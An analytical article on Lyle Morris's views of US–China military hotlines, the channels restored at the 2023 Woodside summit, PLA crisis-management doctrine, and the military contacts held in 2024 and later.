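# Lyle Morris on the 2023 Woodside summit and the restored US–China military talks

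## Lyle Morris and what was agreed on military talks at Woodside

On 15 November 2023, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, alongside a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They agreed to reopen official contacts between their armed forces, which China had largely cut off, and to begin government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden called reopening the military contacts "critically important" because accidents come from misunderstandings and the two militaries had no direct way to clear them up.

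Lyle Morris, a senior fellow at the Center for China Analysis, part of the Asia Society Policy Institute think tank, used to work on these contacts from the American side. According to his institute biography, Asia Society's *Lyle J. Morris*, he was at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, from 2011 to 2022, and led projects there on Chinese military modernisation. From 2019 to 2021 he was also country director for China in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, advising on relations between the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) mentions dozens of unclassified wargames at RAND and elsewhere, and argues that predicting Chinese behaviour has to start from the PLA's own doctrinal texts, which are growing scarce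 and out of date. His doubts about hotlines come from reading such texts.

### Why the talks had stopped

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory, and no American lawmaker of her rank had gone there since 1997. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), published by China's foreign ministry on 5 August, listed eight reprisals. The ministry cancelled three military exchanges: a talk between theater commanders (the heads of the two sides' regional commands), the yearly Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which deal with safety at sea and in the air. It also "suspended" cooperation in five civilian areas, including drugs and climate. The difference between "cancelled" and "suspended" turned out to matter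 little, since Xi agreed at Woodside to resume both the defense talks and the work on drugs.

Beijing did not suspend all military contacts after the Pelosi visit, although the Associated Press reporter Baldor (2023) wrote that it had in *Biden meets with China's President Xi Jinping at APEC meeting*. Its list of suspended contacts did not include meetings between defence ministers, and the two defence chiefs talked in November 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* (2023). Embassy attachés also kept seeing officials, and ships and aircraft stayed in radio contact with each other, as Reuters reported in a June 2023 explainer, Inquirer News' *The China-US military chill* (2023).

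Military contacts were in trouble before Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. A senior US defence official told Reuters that since 2021 China had refused or not answered more than a dozen Pentagon requests to talk, and nearly ten more for working-level meetings. According to Baldor, the maritime talks were used only until 2020. The policy talks were last held in September 2021, according to a Pentagon article, Air Force Safety Center's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. Some American officials suspected that the Taiwan visit had only given Beijing an excuse. If they were right, the list of August 2022 formally ended contacts that were already failing, some of them while Morris was still on the China desk or soon after he left it.

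Relations then got worse. In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the continental United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing (Sung, Tsering and colleagues, *Biden and Xi at APEC*, 2023). Nine months later, an official was still talking about how hard it had been to reach anyone important in Beijing at the time (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2023).

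In March 2023 China appointed General Li Shangfu as defence minister. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 over a purchase of Russian weapons, and Chinese officials wanted the sanctions lifted before he met his US counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Americans replied that the sanctions did not prevent a meeting. At a defence conference in Singapore that June, the two men only shook hands. Over the same two years, US forces recorded more than 180 Chinese intercepts of their aircraft, more than in the previous decade.

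China resisted reopening military talks almost until the summit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came to Washington in late October, and sources told Magnier, in *Xi-Biden summit*, that he "scoffed" at a question about military guard rails and said the best one would be for the US to keep its commitments on Taiwan. On 9 November a White House official described the Chinese as "reluctant" and promised that Biden would press the point. Xi ultimately granted the American request to reopen the talks.

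### Who talks to whom

Biden and Xi named four channels, and they differ a good deal in rank and purpose.

"High-level military-to-military communication" is the vaguest of them. A senior US official told Baldor that it meant Austin could meet China's defence minister once China had appointed one. A US defense secretary is directly below the president in the chain of command, but China's minister, as the South China Morning Post pointed out, has a largely diplomatic role and no decision-making power over the military. The two can exchange messages or set a tone, but the Chinese minister cannot order a pilot to keep his distance. The phrase also covers the top uniformed officers, who were the first to hold such talks, in December 2023.

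The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are a yearly meeting of senior defence officials, first held in Washington in December 2006. The officials review policy and plan further contacts, and past rounds have covered military exchanges, US arms sales to Taiwan and safety at sea. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), Michael Chase, the US deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Major General Song Yanchao. Song was deputy director of the international cooperation office of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. Officials in these posts draft positions and arrange visits, but don't command ships or aircraft.

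Working-level officers meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two governments signed in 1998. Judging by the 2024 session that Joint Base San Antonio reported, they review particular incidents and discuss how crews should behave when operating near each other. Because these reviews happen after the event, they can't help a commander whose aircraft has just collided with the other side's. When a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan in 2001, the agreement did little to help either side in the crisis that followed.

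Calls between theater commanders are the talks closest to military operations. The PLA divides China into regional theater commands; the Eastern covers Taiwan and the Southern covers the South China Sea. The head of US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii is responsible for both areas. In 2023 that was Admiral John Aquilino, who told reporters that October that he had been asking to speak to the Eastern and Southern commanders for "going on two and a half years". "I have yet to have one of those requests accepted", he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Neither government said after the summit which Chinese theaters would take part.

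### The two readouts

The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). Both accounts list the same four channels in the same order, with slightly different wording.

| Channel | China's list, August 2022 | US readout, November 2023 | Chinese readout, November 2023 |
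|---|---|---|---|
| High-level communication | Not on the list | "resumption" | "resume on the basis of equality and respect" |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | "resumption" | As above |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Cancelled | "resumption" | As above |
| Calls between theater commanders | Cancelled | "resuming" | "conduct" |

Chinese officials had explained a few months before the summit what they meant by the "respect" in "equality and respect." According to a June 2023 Inquirer News explainer, Li and others wanted the United States to show "mutual respect" by reducing its patrols and surveillance off China's coasts and ending arms sales to Taiwan. Washington was not about to do either. The White House left the phrase out of its sentence on military contacts, though both readouts say elsewhere that all countries should treat each other with respect.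 The condition's practical effect has to be inferred. The Americans never publicly accepted it, so it probably did not bind them to anything. But it gave Beijing a reason, already on record, to break off the talks the next time it felt slighted over Taiwan.

The other discrepancy concerns the theater commanders' talks, which the White House described as resuming although Aquilino had never got his call. *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), the China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation of the reprisals, renders the first item as cancelling "the phone call" between theater leaders. Chinese nouns do not mark number, so the singular is the translator's choice, but it fits the Reuters account, in which Beijing scrapped talks that were still being planned. On this evidence, the Chinese verb, "conduct", is more accurate than "resume". The White House may have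 had an older period in mind, since regional US commanders regularly visited China in the decade after 2008, according to Baldor.

On paper, very little of this was new. Beijing had cancelled three of the four channels in August 2022, and the fourth, high-level contact, had lapsed a few months later for other reasons. Only the theater calls were arguably an addition, and China had apparently been ready to arrange at least one before Pelosi's trip. In practice, the promise went a little further than undoing the reprisals, because the policy and maritime talks were already idle when Beijing cancelled them. If both sides had kept to the terms, their officers would have been meeting more regularly than at any time since about 2020.

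Biden also said he had agreed to Xi's proposal that each leader would take the other's calls. This promise appears in neither readout, and it covers the heads of state rather than their militaries. The readouts also don't mention the Defense Telephone Link, the hotline between the defence ministries that dates from 2008, and they contain no commitment on intercepts and no dates.

Sarah Beran, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council, briefed the region's press after the summit. She conceded that the two sides had so far agreed only to start discussing what to do and how, according to Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023). In her view, the summit had supplied "a signal from the very top". That has some value in a system where officers will not take a call without permission. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American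 Security, a Washington think tank, was warier. He told Tandon (2023), in *US sees wins in China summit but tumultuous year looms*, that past agreements to talk had often come to nothing because "the meetings never happen". Jian Zhang of the University of New South Wales, speaking to the South China Morning Post, saw the reopening as more a product of warmer relations than a cause of them, and expected that China could cut the talks again if tension returned, a view that the history since 2020 supports.

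### An empty ministry and Morris's comments that winter

China had no defence minister at the time of the summit. Li had dropped out of public view in August, and Beijing dismissed him in October without giving a reason or naming a successor. Beran said that minister-level talks would "probably" have to wait. On 29 December, Beijing appointed Admiral Dong Jun, a former navy commander who had also been a vice commander in the Southern theater. He was not known to be under US sanctions (Rappler, 2023), so the dispute that had kept Li and Austin from holding talks no longer applied.

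Morris commented on the purge that same day in a post on X, quoted by Mothership (2023), in which he counted at least nine senior officers removed in recent months. He called it one of the largest purges in decades in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, and in the department that buys the PLA's equipment. He traced all of it back to Li, who had once run that department. He thought the most likely explanations were a major corruption scandal or an intelligence leak, and he considered a "soft coup" unlikely but did not rule it out. He drew no lesson for the talks with Washington, but a fairly obvious one is that the American officers about to reopen contact with China's high command might see their counterparts disappear without explanation.

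Morris appears to have published no comment on the summit itself between November 2023 and early 2024, but two of his colleagues did comment. Rorry Daniels, the institute's managing director, told The Hill that the meeting was an important step forward but not a breakthrough on strategic mistrust. Bates Gill, who ran the centre where Morris works, was less optimistic about Chinese officers attending joint military conferences. "They've never taken it all that seriously in the past", he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi and Biden agreed on easy steps* (2023).

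Morris's attention that winter was on Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January. He wrote a short chapter on it and the coming American election for the Asia Society Policy Institute's *China 2024* (2024), an outlook for the year published on 30 January. The chapter does not discuss Woodside or the military channels, but two of its judgements are relevant to them. Morris expected Xi to spend 2024 signalling peace and stability to the United States while "likely escalating military pressure" on Taiwan, which had just elected Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist. Although he thought Biden had a much stronger personal relationship with Xi than Donald Trump did, he expected long-term rivalry to "probably triumph over personalistic politics".

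Both judgements suggest that the military channels would be fragile, though this is an inference and not something Morris wrote. The channels depended on an understanding between two leaders, one of whom faced an election within the year, and a dispute over Taiwan had led Beijing to cancel them in 2022.

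## Why Morris expects little from a hotline to China's military

Morris and Marcrum (2022) argued in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* that a new hotline to the PLA would give Washington "false hope" of settling disputes faster in a crisis. The article appeared nine days before Beijing cancelled three military exchanges over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Morris was still at RAND, and Kyle Marcrum was an army colonel studying at the US Army War College. They were responding to Lloyd Austin, who had met China's then defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Singapore that June and reportedly urged the PLA to take a more active part in crisis communications. The article predates the Woodside summit by more than a year, but its argument applies to any channel that depends on a Chinese officer answering the phone.

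### What each side wants from a call

American officials see a hotline as a way for two militaries to explain their actions during an incident, keep their forces apart and reduce tension. According to Morris and Marcrum, Beijing treats talking as one part of "crisis management", which also includes exploiting the crisis and influencing how much risk the other side perceives. Chinese leaders can use a hotline to show resolve, assign blame and stall until they are in the strongest position to negotiate.

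Chinese officers also have no authority to speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian party leaders have approved their talking points, and a new hotline does not shorten that process. Mark Esper, a defense secretary under Donald Trump, wrote in his memoir that he could quickly reach Wei to clear up misunderstandings, but Morris and Marcrum suspect he was too hopeful. They also quote Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the region, who complained that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms".

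Morris and Marcrum offer two explanations for an unanswered call and don't choose between them. Officers may be waiting for instructions, which is a weakness of the Chinese system that Beijing might want to fix. Or party leaders may be withholding an answer to gain leverage, in which case no new procedure will shorten the delay. A caller in Washington can't tell which is happening. Much of the dispute over hotlines is about how often each explanation is right.

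### The record of unanswered calls

Morris and Marcrum's first case is the hotline between the two presidents, agreed in 1997, which Bill Clinton said would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice". The National Security Archive recounts that the Chinese pilot died in the EP-3 collision of 1 April 2001. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan, where China held its two dozen crew for nearly two weeks. Nobody used the presidential hotline, and Morris and Marcrum write that China answered no calls for 24 hours, a period that John Keefe, who worked at the US embassy in Beijing, called "the day of phone calls not returned".

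International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), which also cites Keefe, gives a shorter gap of twelve hours, during which the embassy's calls went largely unanswered and the officials who did pick up had nothing to tell. These were also ordinary phone calls rather than hotline calls. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that his staff were trying to reach the foreign ministry, whose officials "weren't accepting any phone calls". The defence ministries had no hotline yet, and neither president tried theirs, so nobody knows whether Jiang Zemin would have answered it. The case is therefore better evidence of how the Chinese government behaves at the start of a crisis than of what hotlines can do. It does support the claim that officers lack authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident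 of April 2001*, Jiang and his diplomats took the lead and the PLA's commanders followed.

International Crisis Group describes two other episodes that are closer tests of the presidential line. The line worked in May 1998, in a crisis that was not between the US and China, when Clinton used it to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A year later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang took a week to accept a call, in which Clinton apologised.

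The second case is the Defense Telephone Link of 2008. Each side is supposed to request a call at least 48 hours ahead, and the other has 24 hours to reply. On the Chinese side, the request goes to an office of the Central Military Commission, which must approve it before the intended officer can take the call. Morris and Marcrum write that the two militaries use the link regularly, but only for routine business. They add that apparently nobody used it in December 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and set off a week-long standoff. This is weak evidence against the link, because Washington may not have tried to use it.

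Former American officials gave the Associated Press better examples in February 2023, in a report that Fortune published as *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders. "Nothing would happen", Sedney said. Kristen Gunness was advising the head of the US Navy in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. "It just rang", she said of the attempt to call, and the two militaries did not talk for some 24 hours.

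The same report covered Austin's call to Wei, made within hours after the US shot down the Chinese balloon. Wei declined the call, and five days later his ministry explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. This open refusal on political grounds suggests deliberate silence more than bureaucratic delay, although the five days the ministry took to explain it mean that delay may also have played a part.

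An episode in the autumn of 2020 contradicts Morris and Marcrum's statement that the Defense Telephone Link carried only routine business. A rumour had spread in Beijing that the United States was about to attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands. Chad Sbragia, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, both used the link to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming. Sbragia told International Crisis Group that Chinese officials replied that the information was extremely important. Morris was working on China at the Pentagon at the time, but he and Marcrum don't mention the episode. High-level calls on the link also rose from two in 2017 to seven in 2020.

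Their broader argument mostly holds despite this example, because Chinese officials who feared an attack wanted to hear from Washington and had nothing to gain by stalling. International Crisis Group itself concluded that the link can help prevent a crisis but would probably be of limited value during one.

### What Morris takes from PLA texts

To explain why Chinese officials failed to answer in these cases, Morris and Marcrum turn to the 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA text with a chapter on preventing and handling military crises.

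One passage describes "smart crisis management" as avoiding "unfavorable crises" rather than stepping in after they break out. The PLA blames American military activity near China for such crises, so Morris and Marcrum infer that it thinks the Americans are responsible for removing the cause. China's defence ministry took nearly the same position in December 2021, when it called US ships, aircraft and exercises "the root cause" of safety problems at sea and in the air.

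Another passage advises the reader to "grasp the art of communication" by releasing the necessary information, concealing intentions and choosing the channel and timing with care. Morris and Marcrum conclude that the PLA may not talk at all, for fear of giving something away. But the passage treats some openness as necessary, so it is better evidence that the PLA would talk selectively than that it would stay silent.

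A third passage recommends military coercion and, if the enemy still will not yield, "a small battle" to stop a larger war. This is the most worrying of the three for anyone who relies on a hotline, because commanders who see a limited attack as a way to end a crisis have good reason to keep their plans from the other side's generals. None of the quoted passages mentions stalling on the telephone, however. Morris and Marcrum inferred that from the doctrine and the earlier incidents.

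Some Chinese civilian scholars also count escalation among the tools of crisis management. Amanda Hsiao, an International Crisis Group analyst, cites two of them in *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*. One, Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, considers escalation "often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Both regard China's missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996 as a success. Another contributor, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, doubted that civilian academics reflect what senior PLA officers think, but these two scholars agree with the PLA text on escalation.

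Morris went further into the doctrine in a later paper, *China's Views on Escalation and Crisis Management and Implications for the United States*. He discussed it in a podcast, the German Marshall Fund's *China’s View on Escalation and Crisis Management*, and in a talk on 26 March 2025. According to the summary of the talk, NSI's *China’s Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025), he described a Chinese strategy called "effective control" (*youxiao kongzhi*), meant to guide political and military decisions as a crisis unfolds. It has four elements:

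- **Shaping the situation:** Chinese leaders try to influence events through what they tell the adversary and their own public.
- **Controlling escalation:** They pursue their strategic aims while avoiding conventional war.
- **Curbing the war:** They use limited attacks, for example on computer networks or infrastructure, to pressure the adversary into submission.
- **Winning the war:** If open fighting comes anyway, they commit everything available.

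The strategy combines deterrence (stopping an opponent from acting) with compellence (changing what the opponent is already doing). Morris says China mainly wants to keep the risk of war low until conditions favour it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute also traces the term to the 2013 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, but counts three core concepts and includes peacetime work such as keeping China's periphery stable.

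For hotlines, this account changes the emphasis of the 2022 article. Chinese leaders who are shaping a situation will communicate a great deal, much of it in public, and a private call from the Pentagon is only one opportunity to do so. They may answer it when it helps and ignore it when it doesn't. NBR's *Planning for Escalation*, a survey of two decades of Chinese writing, is consistent with this. It found a shared confidence that a country with the right tools can control escalation, and described PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk. Such planners would want a line for learning what the Americans are doing, as they did in October 2020, but would have less reason to answer questions about themselves.

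All of this depends on how reliable such books are. In his July 2026 essay, Morris calls the doctrinal texts that analysts rely on "woefully outdated". China tightened its limits on publishing military information online in February 2025. He wants the US government to revive its public translation service for foreign military writing, and he accepts that reasonable analysts can interpret the remaining sources differently. The essay is about sources rather than hotlines, but its caution applies to his own work, because his account of "effective control" relies on a book from 2013 and the passages on crisis communication are from 2020.

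### What he would do instead

Morris and Marcrum still wanted Washington to talk to the PLA. Their first recommendation was to treat crisis management as part of deterrence. American officials would use calls to show resolve under Chinese pressure "instead of trying to resolve the problem".

Second, they recommended that Washington fix its own decision process. The National Security Council would normally coordinate a response among Indo-Pacific Command, the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing, but they thought it had too few people to do so. They wanted a clear chain of command, with named contacts and plans for public statements, and wanted officials to rehearse it. This is their most solid proposal, because it would help whatever the reason for Chinese silence and doesn't need Beijing's agreement.

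Finally, they wanted the two militaries to discuss what each means by a "crisis". The Crisis Communications Working Group had met for this purpose in October 2020, and they proposed reviving it, perhaps as the "Crisis Management Working Group", to focus on preventing and de-escalating crises. The group now meets again as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, most recently on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

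The first proposal could undermine the last. If American officials use the hotline mainly to show resolve, much as Morris thinks Beijing does, Chinese officers will have less reason to believe them in a working group on de-escalation. His advice in 2025 stayed close to the first proposal. According to NSI, he wanted Washington to stop China from controlling the story of a crisis, impose consequences for its "gray zone" actions (pressure short of open war), and make clear that the United States and its allies would respond decisively.

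### Whether the silence is a tactic

Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, explains the same silence differently. He has helped run crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers for more than 15 years. In *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, his Quincy Institute manual for American officials, he warns them against mistaking a slow reply for a hostile act. He thinks Chinese leaders do not respond until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, what line to take and what outcome they want. An American participant in the EP-3 negotiations similarly said in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* that the Chinese "needed this time to decide how they were going to solve this problem". Swaine thinks decisions have probably become somewhat quicker since then, partly because Xi has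 concentrated power.

This is the best reply to Morris, but it does not rule out his reading. In his manual, Swaine describes Chinese leaders as assigning blame to seize the initiative and leave the Americans with the burden of de-escalating. He also cites an argument within the PLA that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it. Leaders who need a day to agree on a line may also find the day's silence useful. Neither man has direct evidence of what Chinese leaders are thinking, since Morris works largely from texts and Swaine relies heavily on games played by former officials and people who never held office. Most likely, delay often starts as procedure and becomes a tactic if the crisis drags on.

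The two men differ more clearly on what to build. In the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, written in 2024, Swaine agreed that managing a crisis takes "far more than a hotline", but he still wanted more channels. One would connect Indo-Pacific Command with the PLA's joint staff or its theater commands and be staffed around the clock. Another would let trusted current or former officials explain their governments' signals off the record.

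International Crisis Group is closer to Morris's view. It thought new hotlines "unlikely to produce results" and preferred to improve the Defense Telephone Link, perhaps by halving the notice required for a call to 24 hours and the reply time to 12. It also wanted regular defence dialogues and, if possible, joint crisis simulations. An Asia Times analysis suggests using such channels less to resolve military problems and more to convey positions and intentions, roughly as Sbragia and Milley did in 2020.

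Swaine (2026) describes one of his simulations in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*. An American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now beyond the reach of Chinese missiles while its aircraft could still attack. A call explaining the move might have cleared this up, although Swaine also finds that Chinese leaders tend to believe American military movements over diplomatic messages. The exercise also suggests a risk in Morris's first recommendation, because players who saw a withdrawal as preparation for combat would probably find a call meant to show resolve even more threatening.

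Chinese officials also object to such channels because they suspect that Washington wants guardrails so that it can keep operating near China's coast at less risk. They would rather discuss the patrols themselves and American support for Taiwan, but Washington refuses to make those the main subject. The Chinese objection is self-serving but coherent, because if a phone call can keep a collision from escalating, sending a surveillance plane becomes less risky. Hsiao and colleagues include the argument that Beijing resists crisis mechanisms for this reason. A better hotline would not change that calculation, but Chinese operations farther from home might. International Crisis Group expects the PLA to want more predictability as it sends more ships and aircraft near its neighbours' shores.

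Morris never treated the danger as small. He told the Associated Press in February 2023 that he feared another incident like the EP-3 collision, in a climate of hostility and mistrust "where that could go wrong in a hurry". Because the remark appeared in a story about unanswered hotlines, readers could mistake it for a plea for a better one. It fits the 2022 article well enough, since Morris could expect a collision to be dangerous and still doubt that a call would help. But it exposes a gap in his advice. Talks about definitions can only help before a crisis, and shows of resolve may make a fast-moving one worse. That leaves quicker decisions in Washington as his only proposal suited to the emergency he described.

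A hotline to the PLA might also reach the wrong people. The Lowy Institute's *US–China strategic stability doesn’t reach the water* pointed out in November 2026 that the renewed military channels do not yet cover the coast guards and American allies most likely to be involved in an incident at sea.

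## What the restored military talks delivered

The two militaries held their first senior conversation five weeks after the Woodside summit, and by the end of 2024 they had used all four channels that Biden and Xi named. The Pentagon listed most of the contacts below in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

| Date | Contact | Who took part |
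|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2023 | Video call | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; General Liu Zhenli, chief of the PLA's Joint Staff Department |
| 8–9 January 2024 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks, Washington | Michael Chase; Major General Song Yanchao |
| Early April 2024 | Maritime safety working group, Honolulu | Colonel Ian Francis of Indo-Pacific Command; PLA officers |
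| 16 April 2024 | Video call | Lloyd Austin; Admiral Dong Jun |
| 31 May 2024 | Meeting, Singapore | Austin; Dong |
| June 2024 | Terms and Translations Working Group | Working-level officials |
| 9 September 2024 | Video call | Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command; General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command |
| 14–15 September 2024 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks, Beijing | Chase; Major General Ye Jiang |
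| October 2024 | Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group | Working-level officials |
| November 2024 | Maritime safety working group and yearly plenary | Officers from Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA |

The military talks took place in 2024, although Jacob Stokes had warned after the summit that agreements to talk often came to nothing because the meetings were never held.

### From the first call to Singapore

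In the December call, Brown urged the PLA to engage in "substantive dialogue" and keep direct lines open. A week later Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, called the call's outcomes "positive and constructive". He also complained about American deployments in Asia and asked Washington for "concrete actions on the basis of equality and respect", as Kuramitsu (2024) reported in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*. The phrase "on the basis of equality and respect" came from the Chinese summit readout.

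The January policy talks were the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries since January 2020. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024), such sessions usually settle the details of planned exchanges before turning to policy. The two delegations mostly restated their positions on policy. Chase objected to the harassment of Philippine ships in the South China Sea, and China's defence ministry urged the Americans "to take seriously China's concerns". The scheduling was probably more useful than the policy discussion, since the maritime talks and a call between the ministers followed within about three months.

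The Honolulu session of the maritime talks was the first since December 2021, according to the Air Force Safety Center, although Baldor reports that they lapsed a year earlier. The second working group and the plenary in November completed a full yearly round.

Austin had last spoken to a Chinese defence minister in November 2022. According to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*, his April call with Dong covered Ukraine, North Korea, the South China Sea and Taiwan, and he repeated the Woodside promise to hold calls between theater commanders.

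Their meeting in Singapore was a harder test, because the PLA had held large drills around Taiwan the week before, following Lai Ching-te's inauguration as president. The two men still met, though Austin complained about the drills. The Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting* contains two commitments, both of which were met on time: talks between theater commanders "in the coming months" and a meeting of a crisis-communications working group by the end of the year.

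### Morris's low bar

Two days before the Singapore meeting, Morris gave an interview about the military channels. Martin Meiners, a Pentagon spokesman, had just confirmed that Austin would raise a possible communication line between Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's Eastern Theater Command. China's embassy in Washington would not say whether Beijing wanted one and referred instead to what Biden and Xi had agreed.

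Morris called the line a "positive move" but expected its overall effect to be minimal, according to Semafor's *US set to discuss a new military communications channel with Beijing* (2024). He argued, as he and Marcrum had in 2022, that whoever answered for the PLA would be "very limited in what they can say in real time" because Beijing had to vet and approve every statement.

He then described the minimum that would count as success. During a crisis, the American commander calls the PLA, describes the situation he sees and what he is preparing to do, and asks the PLA to confirm that it received the message. If the PLA answers "copy, confirm receipt", Morris said, "that's a win for us".

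A reply of "copy" requires no explanation, negotiation or promise, yet it would be useful before a move as easily misread as the carrier's withdrawal in Swaine's simulation. But getting that reply is harder than it looks. If Beijing vets everything the PLA says, it has to vet "copy" too, unless Chinese leaders authorise their officers in advance to acknowledge messages. Morris did not propose asking for this standing permission, though the idea seems to follow from what he said.

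Morris wanted the line mainly because of Taiwan. He told Semafor that both sides operate there at such a pace that the potential for an accident or a crisis is "quite high". The line would also let Paparo, who had just taken over Indo-Pacific Command, build a rapport with the Chinese officer responsible for the forces near the island. "Positive move" is more favorable than the "false hope" of the 2022 article, but Morris had not changed his mind about what a PLA officer could say.

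Roy Kamphausen, president of the National Bureau of Asian Research, gave two reasons for military talks that hold even if nobody answers in an emergency. He wrote to Semafor that the talks "can play a reassuring role with allies", and that the Pentagon has long believed direct communication can help deter adversaries. Talks could plausibly reassure allies near China that fear an accidental war between it and the United States. The deterrence argument is close to Morris and Marcrum's advice to use calls to show resolve.

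This argument is less persuasive for the Philippines. Chinese and Philippine ships collided in August 2024, and China used some 40 vessels to block the resupply of a Philippine ship at Sabina Shoal, according to the Associated Press report *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions*, published by ABC News. Chase raised Philippine complaints in both rounds of policy talks that year, but the results offered Manila little comfort beyond hearing its case made in Beijing.

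### The Southern call and the missing Eastern line

In September 2024, almost ten months after Woodside, Paparo got the call that his predecessor, John Aquilino, had been requesting since about the spring of 2021. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) dates the call to 9 September, five days before Chase opened the second round of policy talks in Beijing. Later that month Wu flew to Hawaii for a conference of defence chiefs that Paparo hosted.

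The call does not meet Morris's standard. Paparo and Wu spoke during a period of relative calm, over the Defense Telephone Link, which normally requires 48 hours' notice. The call showed that Beijing would let a theater commander talk to the Americans by prior arrangement, but not whether it would have let Wu answer an hour after a collision.

Wu also commanded the wrong theater for Morris's purpose. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, had asked for dialogue with both the Eastern and Southern commanders, but in 2024 the Americans spoke only with the Southern one. Morris also feared a repeat of the EP-3 collision off Hainan, and Wu would still be the right commander to call in that case.

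The Eastern command's reasons for holding back can only be inferred. China regards Taiwan as a domestic question in which foreigners have no say, as The Diplomat's *The Resumption of China-US Military Dialogue and the Limits of the Thaw* describes at some length. A regular line between the US command in Hawaii and the officer who would command an attack on the island could look like an admission that the Americans do have a say. Incidents in the South China Sea raise this concern less, so Beijing could more easily open a line to the Southern command.

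The PLA held another exercise around Taiwan, Joint Sword-2024B, in mid-October 2024. The Pentagon's list of that year's contacts includes no call to the Eastern commander, during the exercise or at any other time that year, and no call identified as an effort by either side to deal with an incident as it happened. The Americans may not have tried to call, so the list doesn't prove that a call would have failed, but the restored channels have no known success of the kind Morris described.

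Paparo finally met an Eastern Theater commander, General Yang Zhibin, almost two years after his call with the Southern Theater commander. They talked at the defence chiefs' conference in Victoria, Canada, held from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *中美两大战区司令首度会晤，聚焦降低军事误判风险* (2026) called it the first bilateral meeting between the two and reported that they agreed open senior channels help to reduce miscalculation and keep encounters between their forces safe and professional. In a statement carried by the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中方在亞太國防軍司令會議倡加強地區防務合作* (2026), China's defence ministry confirmed that Yang led its delegation and that the Chinese met the Americans there. Morris had wanted a rapport between these two commands, and the Victoria meeting was a start. Neither report mentions a telephone line between the commands.

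### Talks about how to talk

Morris and Marcrum had wanted to revive the crisis-communications working group. In October 2024 its members discussed how to increase engagement "during times of high tension", which was directly relevant to the problem of unanswered calls. The Pentagon counted this as the group's second meeting, so the first was presumably the one in October 2020.

The Terms and Translations Working Group first met in June 2024 to clarify key terms in defence discussions. It closely resembles their proposal for talks on what each side means by a "crisis", though there is no sign that either government took the idea from them. Shared definitions cannot make either side answer the other, but they might prevent arguments over wording once one does.

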